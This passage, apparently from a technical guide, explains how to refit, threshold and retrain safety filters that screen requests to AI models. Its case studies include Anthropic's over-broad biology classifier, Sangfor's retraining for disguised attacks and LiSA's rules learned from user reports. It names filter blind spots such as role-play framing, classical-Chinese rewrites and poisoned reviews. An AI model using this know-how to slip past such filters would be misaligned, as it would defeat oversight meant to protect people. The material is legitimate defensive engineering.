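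A smaller learning rate reduces these effects. At a rate of 0.01, the correction would lower the wrongly blocked request's score by only 0.012 points, and it would take more than 40 similar corrections to let the request through. By then the operator would be averaging over many errors, and a calculation over the whole set does that better.

Stern's formula has an extra factor, y(1 − y), which comes from measuring errors by their squares. Because of this factor, the program barely changes its weights after its most confident mistakes. If the filter gives an acceptable request a 99% probability of being a violation, Stern's step is about 100 times smaller than the logistic one. This offers some protection against wrong labels, since the reviewer is sometimes wrong, but it is a poor way to correct a detector that is confidently wrong. Stern's program also offers the logarithmic measure as an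 option.

### Fitting all the reviews together

Batch fitting looks for the weights that work best across all the reviewed requests, so their order doesn't matter. It needs a measure of how badly the weights do on each request. The standard choice is log-loss, which is −ln p for a violating request and −ln(1 − p) for an acceptable one. Log-loss is small when the filter was confident and right, and very large when it was confident and wrong. The operator then minimises:

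v₁ × loss₁ + … + vₙ × lossₙ + λ × [(w₁ − old w₁)² + (w₂ − old w₂)² + …]

Each v is a request's sampling weight. The last term penalizes moving away from the old weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. A very large λ keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and a λ of 0 removes the penalty.

In a simple linear model with one factor, the new weight is a weighted average of the old weight and the weight that the new data alone would give. Suppose the old weight is 4 and the new data alone would give 6. If the data and the penalty count equally, the new weight is 5. If the data count a tenth as much as the penalty, it is 4.18. Logistic regression behaves similarly for small changes, so a few odd reviews can't greatly change weights based on thousands of reviews.

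*Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (van Wieringen and Binder, 2020) uses this penalty to update a model each time a new batch of data arrives. It also gives a Bayesian interpretation, in which the penalty expresses a prior belief that the right weights are close to the old ones. In the paper's simplest linear case, each update multiplies the error in a starting weight by λ ÷ (1 + λ). With a λ of 3, 75% of that error remains after one update and 24% after five. But the proof assumes that the true relationship stays the same from batch to batch. If attackers change their methods every month, a strong penalty keeps the filter tuned to last month's attacks.

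The sampling weights can make the penalty too weak. In the running example, 3,300 reviews stand for 1,000,000 requests, so without an adjustment the loss is as large as if people had labelled all million. A λ chosen for a few thousand examples would then have almost no effect. Dividing every sampling weight by their average, 303, prevents this. The operator can choose λ by fitting on part of the reviews and checking the log-loss on the rest. Van Wieringen and Binder do this and also set a minimum penalty, so that one unusual batch can't replace everything learned before.

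Bounds on the weights can protect functions that the penalty doesn't. For example, with a bias of −4 and a threshold of 0, a detector that must be able to block a request by itself needs a weight of at least 4, and the operator can require this in the fit. If the fit can also change the bias, the weight and bias must sum to at least 0.

The risk score in *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that use tools, is a logistic regression on nine factors, fitted in one batch. The developers used 240 examples to fit the weights, 60 to calibrate the probabilities, 63 to choose the thresholds and 128 for testing. Using separate sets is good practice, but 63 examples are very few for choosing a threshold that has to work on live traffic. Even if all 63 were harmless and the filter blocked none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be nearly 5%.

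### Why errors alone are the wrong data

Fitting the weights only to the filter's mistakes would reverse the scoring formula. In a set of errors, every blocked request is acceptable and every allowed request violates policy, so a high risk score always goes with an acceptable request. Multiplying the bias and all the weights in the worked example by −1 would therefore classify every error correctly. Sign limits would prevent the reversal, but the fit would still push the weights toward 0.

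Correct decisions supply evidence that the errors lack, so the fit should include all 3,300 reviews in the running example (228 errors, 80 correct blocks and 2,992 correctly allowed requests). SpamAssassin's *Cleaning a Mail Corpus* asks volunteers for easy spam as well as hard, and warns that legitimate mail consisting only of reported false positives "will produce bad data". At Uber, Pal and colleagues review disagreements between the filter and an AI judge, along with a sample of the cases where the two agree.

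### How weighting reverses the apparent lesson

The reviewers in the running example found 220 false positives and 8 misses. Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that the filter is far too strict. They look different once each error counts for the number of requests it stands for and, if the operator considers a miss 50 times as bad as a wrong block, for its cost:

| | False positives | Misses | Ratio |
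|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that reviewers found | 220 | 8 | 27.5 to 1 |
| With sampling weights (10 and 20) | 2,200 | 160 | 13.75 to 1 |
| With a cost of 50 for each miss | 2,200 | 8,000 | 1 to 3.6 |

Misses now account for 78% of the total loss. Their majority share is fairly robust to chance, since the 8 misses could plausibly represent as few as 70, which would still add 3,500 to the loss. It is less robust to the cost ratio, because at any ratio below 13.75 false positives would add more to the loss than misses.

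*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, 2026) describes an automated system that has retrained a security company's request filter since April 2026. The system rebalances each batch of training data based on the direction in which the filter errs, which is sensible if it measures that direction correctly. In the running example, it would collect more harmless requests if it used the raw error counts, but more violations if it weighted the errors.

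Given the reversal, the operator should adjust the weights rather than simply lower the threshold. The band just under the threshold contains 20,000 requests, of which an estimated 160, or 0.8%, are violations. Because a miss counts as much as 50 wrong blocks, blocking reduces the total loss only where more than about 2% of requests are violations. Blocking the whole band would remove 8,000 units of loss but add 19,840 wrong blocks, raising the total from 10,200 to 22,040. The new weights need to score the misses above the harmless requests around them. Catching half of these misses would justify up to 4,000 extra wrong blocks.

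A wrong label distorts a fit with cost weights even more than it distorts an error count. A single apparent miss in the lowest band adds about 24,400 units (488.5 × 50) to the loss, more than twice as much as all the other errors combined. If that label is wrong, the fit will shift the filter's weights to catch a harmless request. The operator can cap the weight on such errors, which makes the fit more stable but undercounts the misses that the filter is least able to detect.

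In theory, fitting enough data without sampling weights would give the same result if the log-odds rose linearly with each factor and a request's chance of review depended only on its factors. Real filters meet the first condition only roughly, and appeals violate the second, because people are more likely to appeal when the block was wrong. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), an account of Google's advertising models, gives a similar reason for weighting. Google discards many of the ads that nobody clicked, and gives the remaining unclicked ads more weight to keep the predicted click rates accurate.

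### Applying the cost only once

The operator can include the cost ratio in the fit or in the threshold, but not both. Counting each violation 50 times in the fit makes the predicted odds about 50 times too high. A request with a 2% chance of being a violation then gets a predicted probability of about 50%, so the threshold should be 50%. If the fit uses only the sampling weights, its probabilities are realistic, and the threshold should be the 2% given by the cost rule.

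Suppose someone accounts for the costs of errors in both the fit and the threshold. An average request in the running example has a 0.1% chance of violating policy, which the cost-weighted fit inflates to 4.8%. With a threshold of 2%, the filter blocks it. The filter also blocks any other request with a true probability above 0.04%, including some that look less than half as risky as the average. This mistake is easy to make when one team fits the weights and another sets the thresholds.

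*PBODL* (2017), which describes Tencent's advertising system, gives a formula for undoing this kind of inflation:

q = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ w)

In the original, w is the share of unclicked ads kept for training, p is the model's output and q is the corrected probability. Counting each violation 50 times has the same effect as keeping one acceptable request in 50, so w is 0.02 and an output of 50% becomes 2%.

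Elkan proved a theorem on how to adjust the proportions of training examples to reflect how serious each kind of error is, but preferred to account for seriousness when setting the threshold. The log then contains probabilities that reviewers can check against the observed frequency of violations. Weighting errors by seriousness during fitting may still help when the straight-line formula is a poor approximation, because it changes which errors the fitting reduces most.

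### Moving only the threshold

Raising the threshold by 0.3 has the same effect as lowering the bias by 0.3. Changing either one makes the filter stricter or looser for all requests without changing how they rank. According to *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, recalibration, which multiplies a model's log-odds by one constant and adds another, also leaves the ranking unchanged.

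In the worked example, the acceptable request scores 0.5 and the violating one 0.2, so no threshold can block the violating request and allow the acceptable one. The violating request is 0.1 lower in the first factor and 0.1 higher in the third, so it would score higher than the acceptable one if the third weight were larger than the first. That change is too large to base on two requests, but a few hundred similar pairs would justify it.

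Seewald, in *Combining Bayesian and Rule Score Learning*, tested both approaches on SpamAssassin with the mail of three colleagues. One version refitted the rule scores and then raised the threshold until no legitimate message in the training data counted as spam. In the largest mailbox, this reduced wrong blocks from 0.79% to 0.14% but let 45.5% of spam through. Another version retrained SpamAssassin's text classifier on the messages that the filter had got wrong and then refitted the scores. In the same mailbox, it wrongly blocked 0.23% and let through only 2.7% of spam. Part of the improvement came from the retrained classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting weights instead of the threshold. It does show that requiring zero false positives is risky, because a single very spam-like legitimate message can then determine the threshold for all mail. The version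 with the raised threshold let through much less spam in the other two mailboxes, 7.3% and 2.1%.

Refitting is riskier when there are few violations to learn from. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, updated a model that predicts whether lung transplant patients will die within a year. Each quarter brought about 456 new patients and 60 deaths:

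| Quarterly update | Numbers estimated | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Constant only | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Everything, from the latest quarter | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Everything, from the latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope near 0 means the predictions are far too extreme. With only four deaths per estimated parameter, refitting everything made the ranking worse and the predictions severely overconfident. Its overall accuracy was not significantly better than that of never updating, whereas changing only the constant gave a clear improvement. With eight quarters of data, refitting did as well as changing only the constant, but no better. The refits had no penalty for moving away from the old weights. Such a penalty would probably have prevented the worst of the damage.

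*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* reports a similar finding for hospital patients with COVID-19, where adjusting the constant alone worked almost as well as full recalibration. But these models started with weights fitted to real patients, and adjusting the constant can't fix weights that were poor from the beginning. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* advises against adjusting only the constant when the original model came from a small sample. In that study, a statistical test favoured refitting, though the measured differences were minor. An expert's guess is an even weaker starting point than a small sample, so the operator of a request filter whose first weights were guessed should plan on one full refit as soon as there are enough labelled violations. After that, most corrections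 can be to the threshold.

### How often to update

A filter could also update its weights after every review. Google's advertising models learn in roughly this way, passing once through the data in the order it arrived. They have an enormous supply of labels because every ad shown is either clicked or not. A request filter relies on reviewers, who produce a few thousand labels a day in the running example, only 88 of them for violations. A bad batch of reviews could change live decisions before anyone noticed. Pal and colleagues rule out automatic updates at Uber, where confirmed errors lead to an investigation but never directly change the active policy.

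Long gaps between updates also cause problems. Rescoring used to be so laborious that SpamAssassin's developers did it infrequently. According to the project's planning notes, rules lost their effectiveness too quickly, and new rules took so long to reach users mainly because they had to be scored. Rescoring now runs every night to set scores for rules added since the last major release, and it uses a genetic algorithm again.

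SpamAssassin's nightly rescoring script, *generate-new-scores*, contains several precautions that would suit a request filter. It stops unless at least ten people have contributed spam and at least ten have contributed legitimate mail, with at least 150,000 messages of each. It treats a rule's existing score as a maximum, so the nightly run can weaken a rule but can't make it stronger than a person intended. An operator more worried about missing harmful requests than about blocking harmless ones might set a minimum instead. The script also uses legitimate mail from the past 84 months but spam from only the past two, since spammers' methods change much faster than ordinary people's writing. An operator who combined old harmless requests with recent attacks would have to reweight them to the current base rate, or the probabilities would be wrong.

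A safeguard against retuning on too little data can also block useful updates. Hardin's *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix* describes a run in April 2026 that found only 66,682 legitimate messages, fewer than even the relaxed minimum of 100,000 in force that night. The script stopped as intended, but this also cancelled a separate calculation that might have had enough data. No update went out, not even finished repairs to faulty rules. Hardin proposed keeping the last good scores for the part that failed and publishing the rest.

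An update can also wait for evidence that the filter needs one. The COVID-19 model was checked on its latest 2,000 patients each time 500 new ones arrived, and was updated only when its calibration error exceeded 0.03. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) applies a similar idea to safety classifiers. Its method first updates a small layer that corrects the classifier's output, and retrains the classifier only if that doesn't fix the problem within a set number of labels. In the paper's tests, the small update was enough in most cases.

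The constant and the weights can therefore be updated on different schedules. In the transplant study, changing the constant every quarter worked slightly better than waiting two years, but refitting everything worked better at longer intervals, when more data had accumulated. For a request filter, this suggests checking the threshold weekly or even daily and refitting the weights only after a few hundred new violations.

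### Risk types with few errors

Even a few hundred violations may take years to collect for a rare type of risk, so its profile can draw on data from the others. The simplest way is to use the same weights for every profile and give each its own bias. The biases must differ because the base rates differ. If one type of violation is a hundred times rarer than another, its baseline log-odds are about 4.6 lower. A bias is only one number, so it can be estimated from a small sample.

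Partial pooling is more flexible. It fits each profile separately but penalises it for moving away from the weights that all profiles share, instead of from its own old weights. As a rough guide:

profile's weight = (n × its own estimate + k × shared weight) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of violations reviewed for this type of risk, and k is the strength of the penalty, expressed as a number of violations. Suppose the shared weight is 4, the weight estimated from a profile's own data alone is 7, and k is 90. The profile's weight is then 4.3 with 10 reviewed violations and 6.25 with 270, so it moves closer to the profile's own estimate as more violations are reviewed. Van Wieringen and Binder show how to use several starting points, such as the profile's old weights and the shared ones, and how to determine from the data how much each should count.

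Seewald's three mailboxes give some idea of what sharing can achieve. He refitted the scores for each using his own mail, the colleague's legitimate mail, or both, always with the same collection of spam:

| Mailbox | Legitimate messages | Wrong blocks, shared mail only | Own legitimate mail only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 363 | 1.10% | 1.65% | 0.55% |
| Middle | 475 | 2.53% | 4.63% | 2.53% |
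| Largest | 2,163 | 1.20% | 0.79% | 0.79% |

Training on their own mail worked less well for the two small mailboxes than training on somebody else's, while the largest mailbox had enough mail of its own. Combining the two sources was never worse than using either alone. The counts are small (0.55% of the smallest mailbox is two messages), and Seewald did not report how much spam these versions let through.

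Sharing a weight makes sense only when the factor means the same thing in each profile. An attempt to manipulate the model is probably a similar warning sign whether the user wants malware or a stranger's address, so its weight is a good candidate for sharing. Personal data matters far more for privacy than for dangerous knowledge, so pooling its weight would make both profiles worse. An operator can set a separate k for each factor to account for these differences.

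When data are too scarce to estimate even the shared weights well, experts can set the starting weights. *Causal-Audit* (2026), a tool that checks whether data meet the assumptions of certain statistical methods, has one logistic formula for each type of risk. Its developers set the first weights from domain knowledge and refined them on 496 datasets with a hierarchical Bayesian method, which treats related quantities as variations on a common pattern. They avoided more flexible models because these might overfit so few datasets. Many request filters will have even less data, since failures in live use are sparse and repeated retraining is often impractical, as *LiSA* (2026) points out. With two or three confirmed errors for a type of risk, the penalty will rightly keep its weights almost unchanged.

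## When to change the rules or the detectors instead of the weights

Changing the weights can't fix some errors, because nothing the filter measures distinguishes the requests it got wrong from those it got right. To fix these errors, the operator has to improve a detector, add a factor or rewrite the policy. These changes usually take more work than refitting the weights, so it helps to sort the reviewed errors into groups of similar requests and find out which fix each group needs.

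### Diagnosing a group of errors

Suppose 50 of the 220 false positives in the running example's sample are requests from nurses and worried parents asking about overdoses. Each scores 0.8 for harmful content, 0.1 for manipulation and 0 for personal data. The correct blocks in the sample include 20 requests from people who want to poison someone, and these have the same three values. Any formula that uses only these factors gives all 70 requests the same score, so the operator can only block them all or allow them all.

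Each reviewed block stands for 10, so the group represents 500 acceptable and 200 violating requests a day. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrong block, blocking them all costs 500 units and allowing them all costs 10,000. The filter is already making the best choice these factors permit. A detector that perfectly separated the two kinds of question would save the remaining 500 units. In general:

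largest possible saving = the smaller of (acceptable requests × C_FP) and (violating requests × C_FN)

*LiSA* proves a version of this for the case where both kinds of error count equally, and uses it to rank groups of requests by how much finer distinctions could reduce errors. The reduction is zero for a group that contains only acceptable or only violating requests, since the same decision is correct for all of them.

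Changing the weights can help when wrong blocks and real violations have different factor scores. For example, another group of wrong blocks might consist of code reviews that score 0.3 for harmful content and 0.9 for manipulation, while the violations with similar risk scores have 0.9 and 0.3. Moving some weight from manipulation to harmful content would separate them. Sometimes the factor scores differ but no weighted sum can separate the two groups, for instance if requests violate policy at both low and high values of a factor but not in between. An operator can check for this by fitting a more flexible model, such as a small decision tree, to the same factors and testing it on reviewed requests left out of the fit. If the tree separates the requests and the weighted sum doesn't, the combining rule needs to change. If both fail, the factors probably lack the necessary information, though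 a small group may contain too few examples to tell.

All of this assumes the labels are right. If two reviewers working independently often disagree about a group, the policy is probably unclear, and a detector trained on their labels would learn the inconsistency.

| What the reviews show | What to change |
|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree about the labels | The written policy |
| Reviewers agree, and the factors differ | The weights, or the combining rule if no weights work |
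| The factors are the same, but the texts differ | A detector, or a rule that refers to the text |
| Even the texts are the same | The information available, for example by checking who is asking |

### Anthropic's rewritten biology rules

Claude Fable 5's biology filter needed more than a new threshold. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 with a filter that deliberately blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so the overall rate did not reflect the near-total block on biology.

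A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests how broad the block was. It used 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects. The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

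With so few questions, the gap between school biology and virology could be chance, but there is no sign that the filter scored virology as riskier. If it didn't score virology higher, a threshold high enough to let the giraffe questions through would have let the virology questions through too. The test recorded only whether the filter blocked each question, not the score, so we can't tell whether virology scored higher.

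In August, Anthropic changed both the rules and the detector. Over several weeks, its staff consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules on what to block, to describe harmless uses in detail. They then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework should now trigger the classifier far less often, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

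Anthropic attributes the reduction to a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but its diagram also shows a narrower safety margin. We can't tell from the 85% figure how much each contributed. A miss rate would help, but Anthropic published none with the update. It says only that it verified the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research.

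The fallback figure alone can't rule out new misses. Of every 100 biology fallbacks before the update, about 15 remain. If more than 15 of the original 100 were requests that Anthropic still wants to block, the new filter must be letting some of them through. There may well have been fewer than that, because a filter that blocks nearly all biology will mostly block harmless questions. The same cut would make a more precise filter miss many more of the requests it should block. In the running example, 85% fewer blocks would leave 450 a day. Even if all 450 were correct, recall would fall from 80% to 45%.

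Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, repeats the 85% but applies it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure covered all biology-related fallbacks, so the two figures describe different groups of requests. The announcement gives no miss rate for biology either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has a section on how well the cybersecurity safeguards cover harmful requests, but no equivalent for biology.

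Fable 5.2 followed in November and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), still has strong biology safeguards. Anthropic's help page for all three versions, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, gives 6 August as the date of the latest biology update. It also lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September, but doesn't give the rates. On the same page, Anthropic invites users to report wrong blocks to help it narrow the safeguards.

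### When the policy or the user makes the difference

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter changed partly because the policy did. Anthropic now lets the model search source code for vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. It expects about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, and in the same announcement describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. But some of the requests now allowed would have been correctly blocked under the old policy, so they don't count as false positives the classifier has learned to avoid. To measure how much the classifier itself improved, an operator would have to relabel a sample of old requests under the new policy and run both classifiers on it.

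Wrong blocks also had a commercial cost. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

In professional biology, even a perfect reading of a request may not show whether it is legitimate. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. A drug developer and a poisoner could ask for help with that step in the same words. Anthropic therefore checks who is asking, as it does in cybersecurity. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions on biology. In effect, this adds a factor that no detector could get from the request. It doesn't help legitimate researchers whom the programme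 hasn't yet admitted.

### Retraining for new threats at Sangfor

Ming describes Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), a system that the security company Sangfor uses to automate much of the work of retraining a detector. A round of retraining begins when Sangfor's security team confirms that the filter is failing on a new threat and collects at least 30 examples. Some threats are familiar harms in a new form, such as requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The team learns of these from customers, its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Others are new kinds of harm in ordinary language, which the team usually learns of when a customer complains. For example, a bank might notice that the filter let through requests for help with gambling.

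SESG also searches live traffic for new kinds of harm. It represents the meaning of each conversation as a list of numbers and measures its average distance to the ten most similar training examples. It keeps conversations that are farther away than 99% of the training examples are from their own nearest neighbours. It groups similar ones and alerts the security team once a group reaches 30 conversations. The team decides whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. This review also makes it harder to poison the training data.

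After that, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. If the threat is a disguise, such as classical Chinese, SESG also applies it to harmless requests so that the filter doesn't learn to block everything written that way. If the threat is a new kind of harm, the harmless examples, such as material that discourages gambling, cover the same topic, so the filter can't rely on the topic alone.

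The results for two of the threats show how differently the original filter had failed:

| Threat | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

Ming concludes that a filter tends to err in one direction on an unfamiliar threat. The filter mostly missed the gambling requests but blocked two-thirds of the acceptable role-play. An operator who saw only the gambling errors might lower the threshold for all traffic and so block even more role-play. An operator who saw only the role-play errors would do the reverse. One-sided errors on one topic are therefore weak evidence that the whole filter is too strict or too loose.

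SESG uses this direction to choose its training data. The deployed filter judges each new example eight times. An example is hard if the filter gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 80% or less. SESG keeps every hard example. It adds one easy example for every two hard ones in the class the filter handles better, harmful or harmless, and one for every four in the other class. For gambling, the published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. SESG added 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, so it kept 2,740 of the original 4,000.

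Training on the hard examples alone worked much worse. On gambling, recall was 89.9% and the false positive rate was 8.8%, which fits the earlier warning about learning only from errors. But training on all 4,000 examples came close to the rebalanced set on gambling, with 96.9% recall and a 2.0% false positive rate, and the two were practically equal on role-play. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new examples, and rebalancing mainly reduced the number needed for training.

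A round takes about 16 hours, including two hours of human work, or 24 hours if the new model needs an extra stage of training. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little available text, for which the language models wrote poor training examples. SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't yet cover harm that builds up over a conversation.

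A threat counts as closed only if the filter's F1 score on it is at least 95%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it depends on the share of requests that are harmful. Sangfor's published rates imply that about 47% of the gambling test set and 66% of the role-play set were harmful. If only 1% of gambling-related requests on a live service violated policy, the retrained filter's precision on them would be about 40%.

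Retraining can also disturb decisions on unrelated requests. After six rounds, the filter's F1 had risen slightly on five of six general safety tests and fallen by 0.2 points on the sixth, where it had dropped by 4 points in the gambling round before recovering. SESG limits such damage by retraining from the base model on all the data it has kept, so the company can discard a bad round completely.

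### Threats that look like ordinary traffic

Ming's team compared SESG with AdaptiveGuard, an earlier system that retrains a filter when requests look unusual. Requests involving two kinds of misinformation, about territorial sovereignty and physical harm, did not look unusual, so AdaptiveGuard never retrained its filter on them. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score was 18.8% for territorial sovereignty and 70.1% for physical harm, compared with 99.1% and 99.2% for SESG.

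On the other four threats, the trigger flagged only 20 to 60% of the examples. The team gave all of SESG's training examples to AdaptiveGuard anyway, and it reached 86 to 94%, against 96 to 98% for SESG. AdaptiveGuard did slightly better than SESG on a published role-play attack that neither had trained on (98.9% against 97.1%).

The comparison favours SESG somewhat, because the six threats were all ones it had closed. Still, AdaptiveGuard's complete failure on misinformation shows that a system that looks for errors only among unusual requests will miss harmful requests that look normal. SESG's own search for unfamiliar meanings could have a similar gap if a new harm closely resembles topics already in the training data. Random reviews of allowed requests can catch such cases because they don't depend on how unusual a request looks.

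### Rules learned from user reports

*LiSA*, a method from researchers at Google and Seoul National University, keeps the filter fixed and adds written rules to its instructions. This works when the filter is a language model that can follow them. After each day, a larger model reads the mistakes that users reported and writes up to three general rules. One rule is that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential professions. When a new request arrives, the system looks up the most relevant rules and gives the filter at most two general ones.

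*LiSA* also looks for groups of similar cases in which some requests should pass and others should not. It writes narrower rules for these groups, and the filter receives at most two of them with each request. For example, coworkers may share information for routine coordination, but they may not share a client's insurance details with someone who has no clear need for them. Such rules can separate requests with identical factor values because the filter applies them to the text of the request.

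A general rule must pass an evidence test before the filter can use it. If s reports have confirmed the rule and c have contradicted it, its unknown accuracy follows this distribution:

accuracy ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The estimate starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and each report then shifts it. The test uses the 5% lower bound, which the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. After s confirming reports and no contradicting ones, the bound is 0.05^(1 ÷ (s + 1)).

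| Confirmations | Contradictions | Share of reports in favour | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 0.87 |

The default threshold is 0.55, which a rule reaches after five confirmations if nobody contradicts it. A simple percentage would give a rule with one confirmation the same score as a rule with twenty.

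A threshold of 0.55 would be too low for many request filters. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrong block, a rule that allows requests should be right about 98% of the time, and reaching a lower bound that high takes about 150 confirmations without a contradiction. A rule that refuses requests could need much less evidence. *LiSA* permits separate thresholds for the two kinds of rule but does not show that they control the balance between misses and wrong blocks.

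The test is also weaker than the table suggests. A new rule's first confirmations include every report from the same day that called for the same verdict, whatever its subject. A rule about medical records could therefore start with confirmations from reports about coworkers' email. The narrower rules don't have to pass the test, and a single case with a different label is enough to create one.

*LiSA*'s authors tested the method on two privacy benchmarks and one of harmful requests to AI agents. They simulated 5 to 10 days with 50 or 60 requests a day and measured the average of the F1 scores for allowing and refusing. The table gives the averages across the three benchmarks on the last day:

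| Method | All reports correct | 10% of labels flipped | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General rules without the evidence test | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| *LiSA* | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With correct reports, removing the evidence test from *LiSA* lowered its score only to 0.959. The narrower rules contributed more, since removing them lowered the score to 0.931. With 20% of labels flipped, removing the evidence test lowered the score to 0.854, and replacing it with a simple percentage gave 0.883.

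These results are encouraging for so little data, but the simulation was easier than real use in two ways. The method received a report of every mistake, including every miss. Real users rarely report misses, so the method would probably learn mostly rules for allowing requests from their reports. The flipped labels were also random, so wrong reports tended to contradict correct ones. Users who share a mistaken view of the policy would make matching errors, and the evidence test would count their agreement as support.

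### Choosing among the changes

The changes differ most in how much data and time they need:

| Change | Data | Time | Ease of explanation | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | A few hundred reviewed violations | Minutes to fit, after the reviews | High, because each factor's contribution is visible | Changes scores throughout the profile |
| Added rule | About five consistent reports at the default threshold | A day in simulation | High for the rule, lower for how the model applies it | Can affect requests that the rule's author didn't foresee |
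| Retrained detector | 30 examples and about 4,000 generated ones | 16 to 24 hours at Sangfor | Low | Can change any decision |
| New policy and retrained detector | Expert judgement and new training data | Several weeks at Anthropic | High for the policy, low for the detector | Changes which decisions count as errors |

Sangfor's filter gives a written reason for each decision after it outputs its verdict. The reason may help a reviewer, but it is not a reliable account of what caused the verdict.

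A written rule is a good temporary fix for a narrow group of errors because an operator can add it quickly and remove it easily. As rules accumulate, they can overlap or conflict, so *LiSA* merges similar ones at each update. A detector that keeps needing new exceptions for the same topic probably needs retraining.

After retraining a detector, the operator usually has to refit the weights too. If the old detector gave harmless medical questions 0.8 and the new one gives them 0.2, a weight chosen for the old scores may be far too low for the new ones. The factor values in the log came from the old detector, so the operator has to run the new one on stored requests before refitting. It can do this only for requests whose text the retention rules allowed it to keep.

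## Testing new weights before release

New weights nearly always beat the old ones on the reviews used to fit them, so that result is weak evidence of how they will do on future traffic. An operator can test them in stages, first on reviews left out of the fit and on the old log, then beside the live filter without affecting its decisions, and then by letting them decide for a small share of users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to that field, recommends much the same order for any safety-critical system, with full release only after the operator has tested rolling back to the old version.

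### Holding out the right data

A test is misleading if its examples closely resemble those used to fit the weights. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained the same classifier twice on artificial prompts, some of which tried to override a model's instructions. When Akhi held back a random 10% for testing, accuracy was 100%, but 70.1% of the held-back prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When Akhi kept three types of attack out of training and put them in the test, accuracy was 75.5%. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a smaller drop for another classifier. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training, so the share of positive-negative pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

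For a risk score, the operator might fit the weights on eight weeks of reviews and test them on the ninth, using only users who don't appear in the first eight. Splitting by time matches real use, where requests are always newer than the weights. Splitting by user is needed because one person may send forty versions of the same jailbreak, and a random split would put some in both the fitting and test data. Attackers can use several accounts, so near-identical texts should also stay together. A handful of weights can't memorise prompts the way a large classifier can, so the gap should be smaller than Akhi's, but a fit can still put too much weight on a factor that only one attack campaign triggered.

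### Replaying the log

In a replay, the operator takes the factor values stored in the audit log, computes the score each request would have had under the new weights, and compares the new decision with the old one. Reviewers then read requests whose decision changed. In the running example, a day's replay might give these estimates:

| Change in decision | Requests | Violating | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
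| Blocked before, allowed now | 900 | 30 | 870 |
| Allowed before, blocked now | 600 | 70 | 530 |

The new weights catch 40 more violations a day and wrongly block 340 fewer requests. Recall rises from 80% to 84%, and precision from 27% to 31%. The operator can estimate the 40 extra catches without knowing how many violations both versions miss, which is the hardest number to get from a log. As *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains, the statistician McNemar showed in 1947 that only the examples on which two versions disagree matter for deciding which is better.

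Replay needs a complete log. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the documentation of a commercial filter, describes a main table of requests and replies that omits anything the filter blocked before it reached the model. An operator who replayed only that table would miss the 870 corrected false positives. The text of blocked requests is in a separate table for the filtering model, if the operator has switched that table on.

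### A gain that hides a loss

Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 violations concern weapons:

| Type of violation | Total | Caught by old weights | Caught by new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 20 | 18 | 8 |
| All others | 980 | 782 | 832 |
| Together | 1,000 | 800 | 840 |
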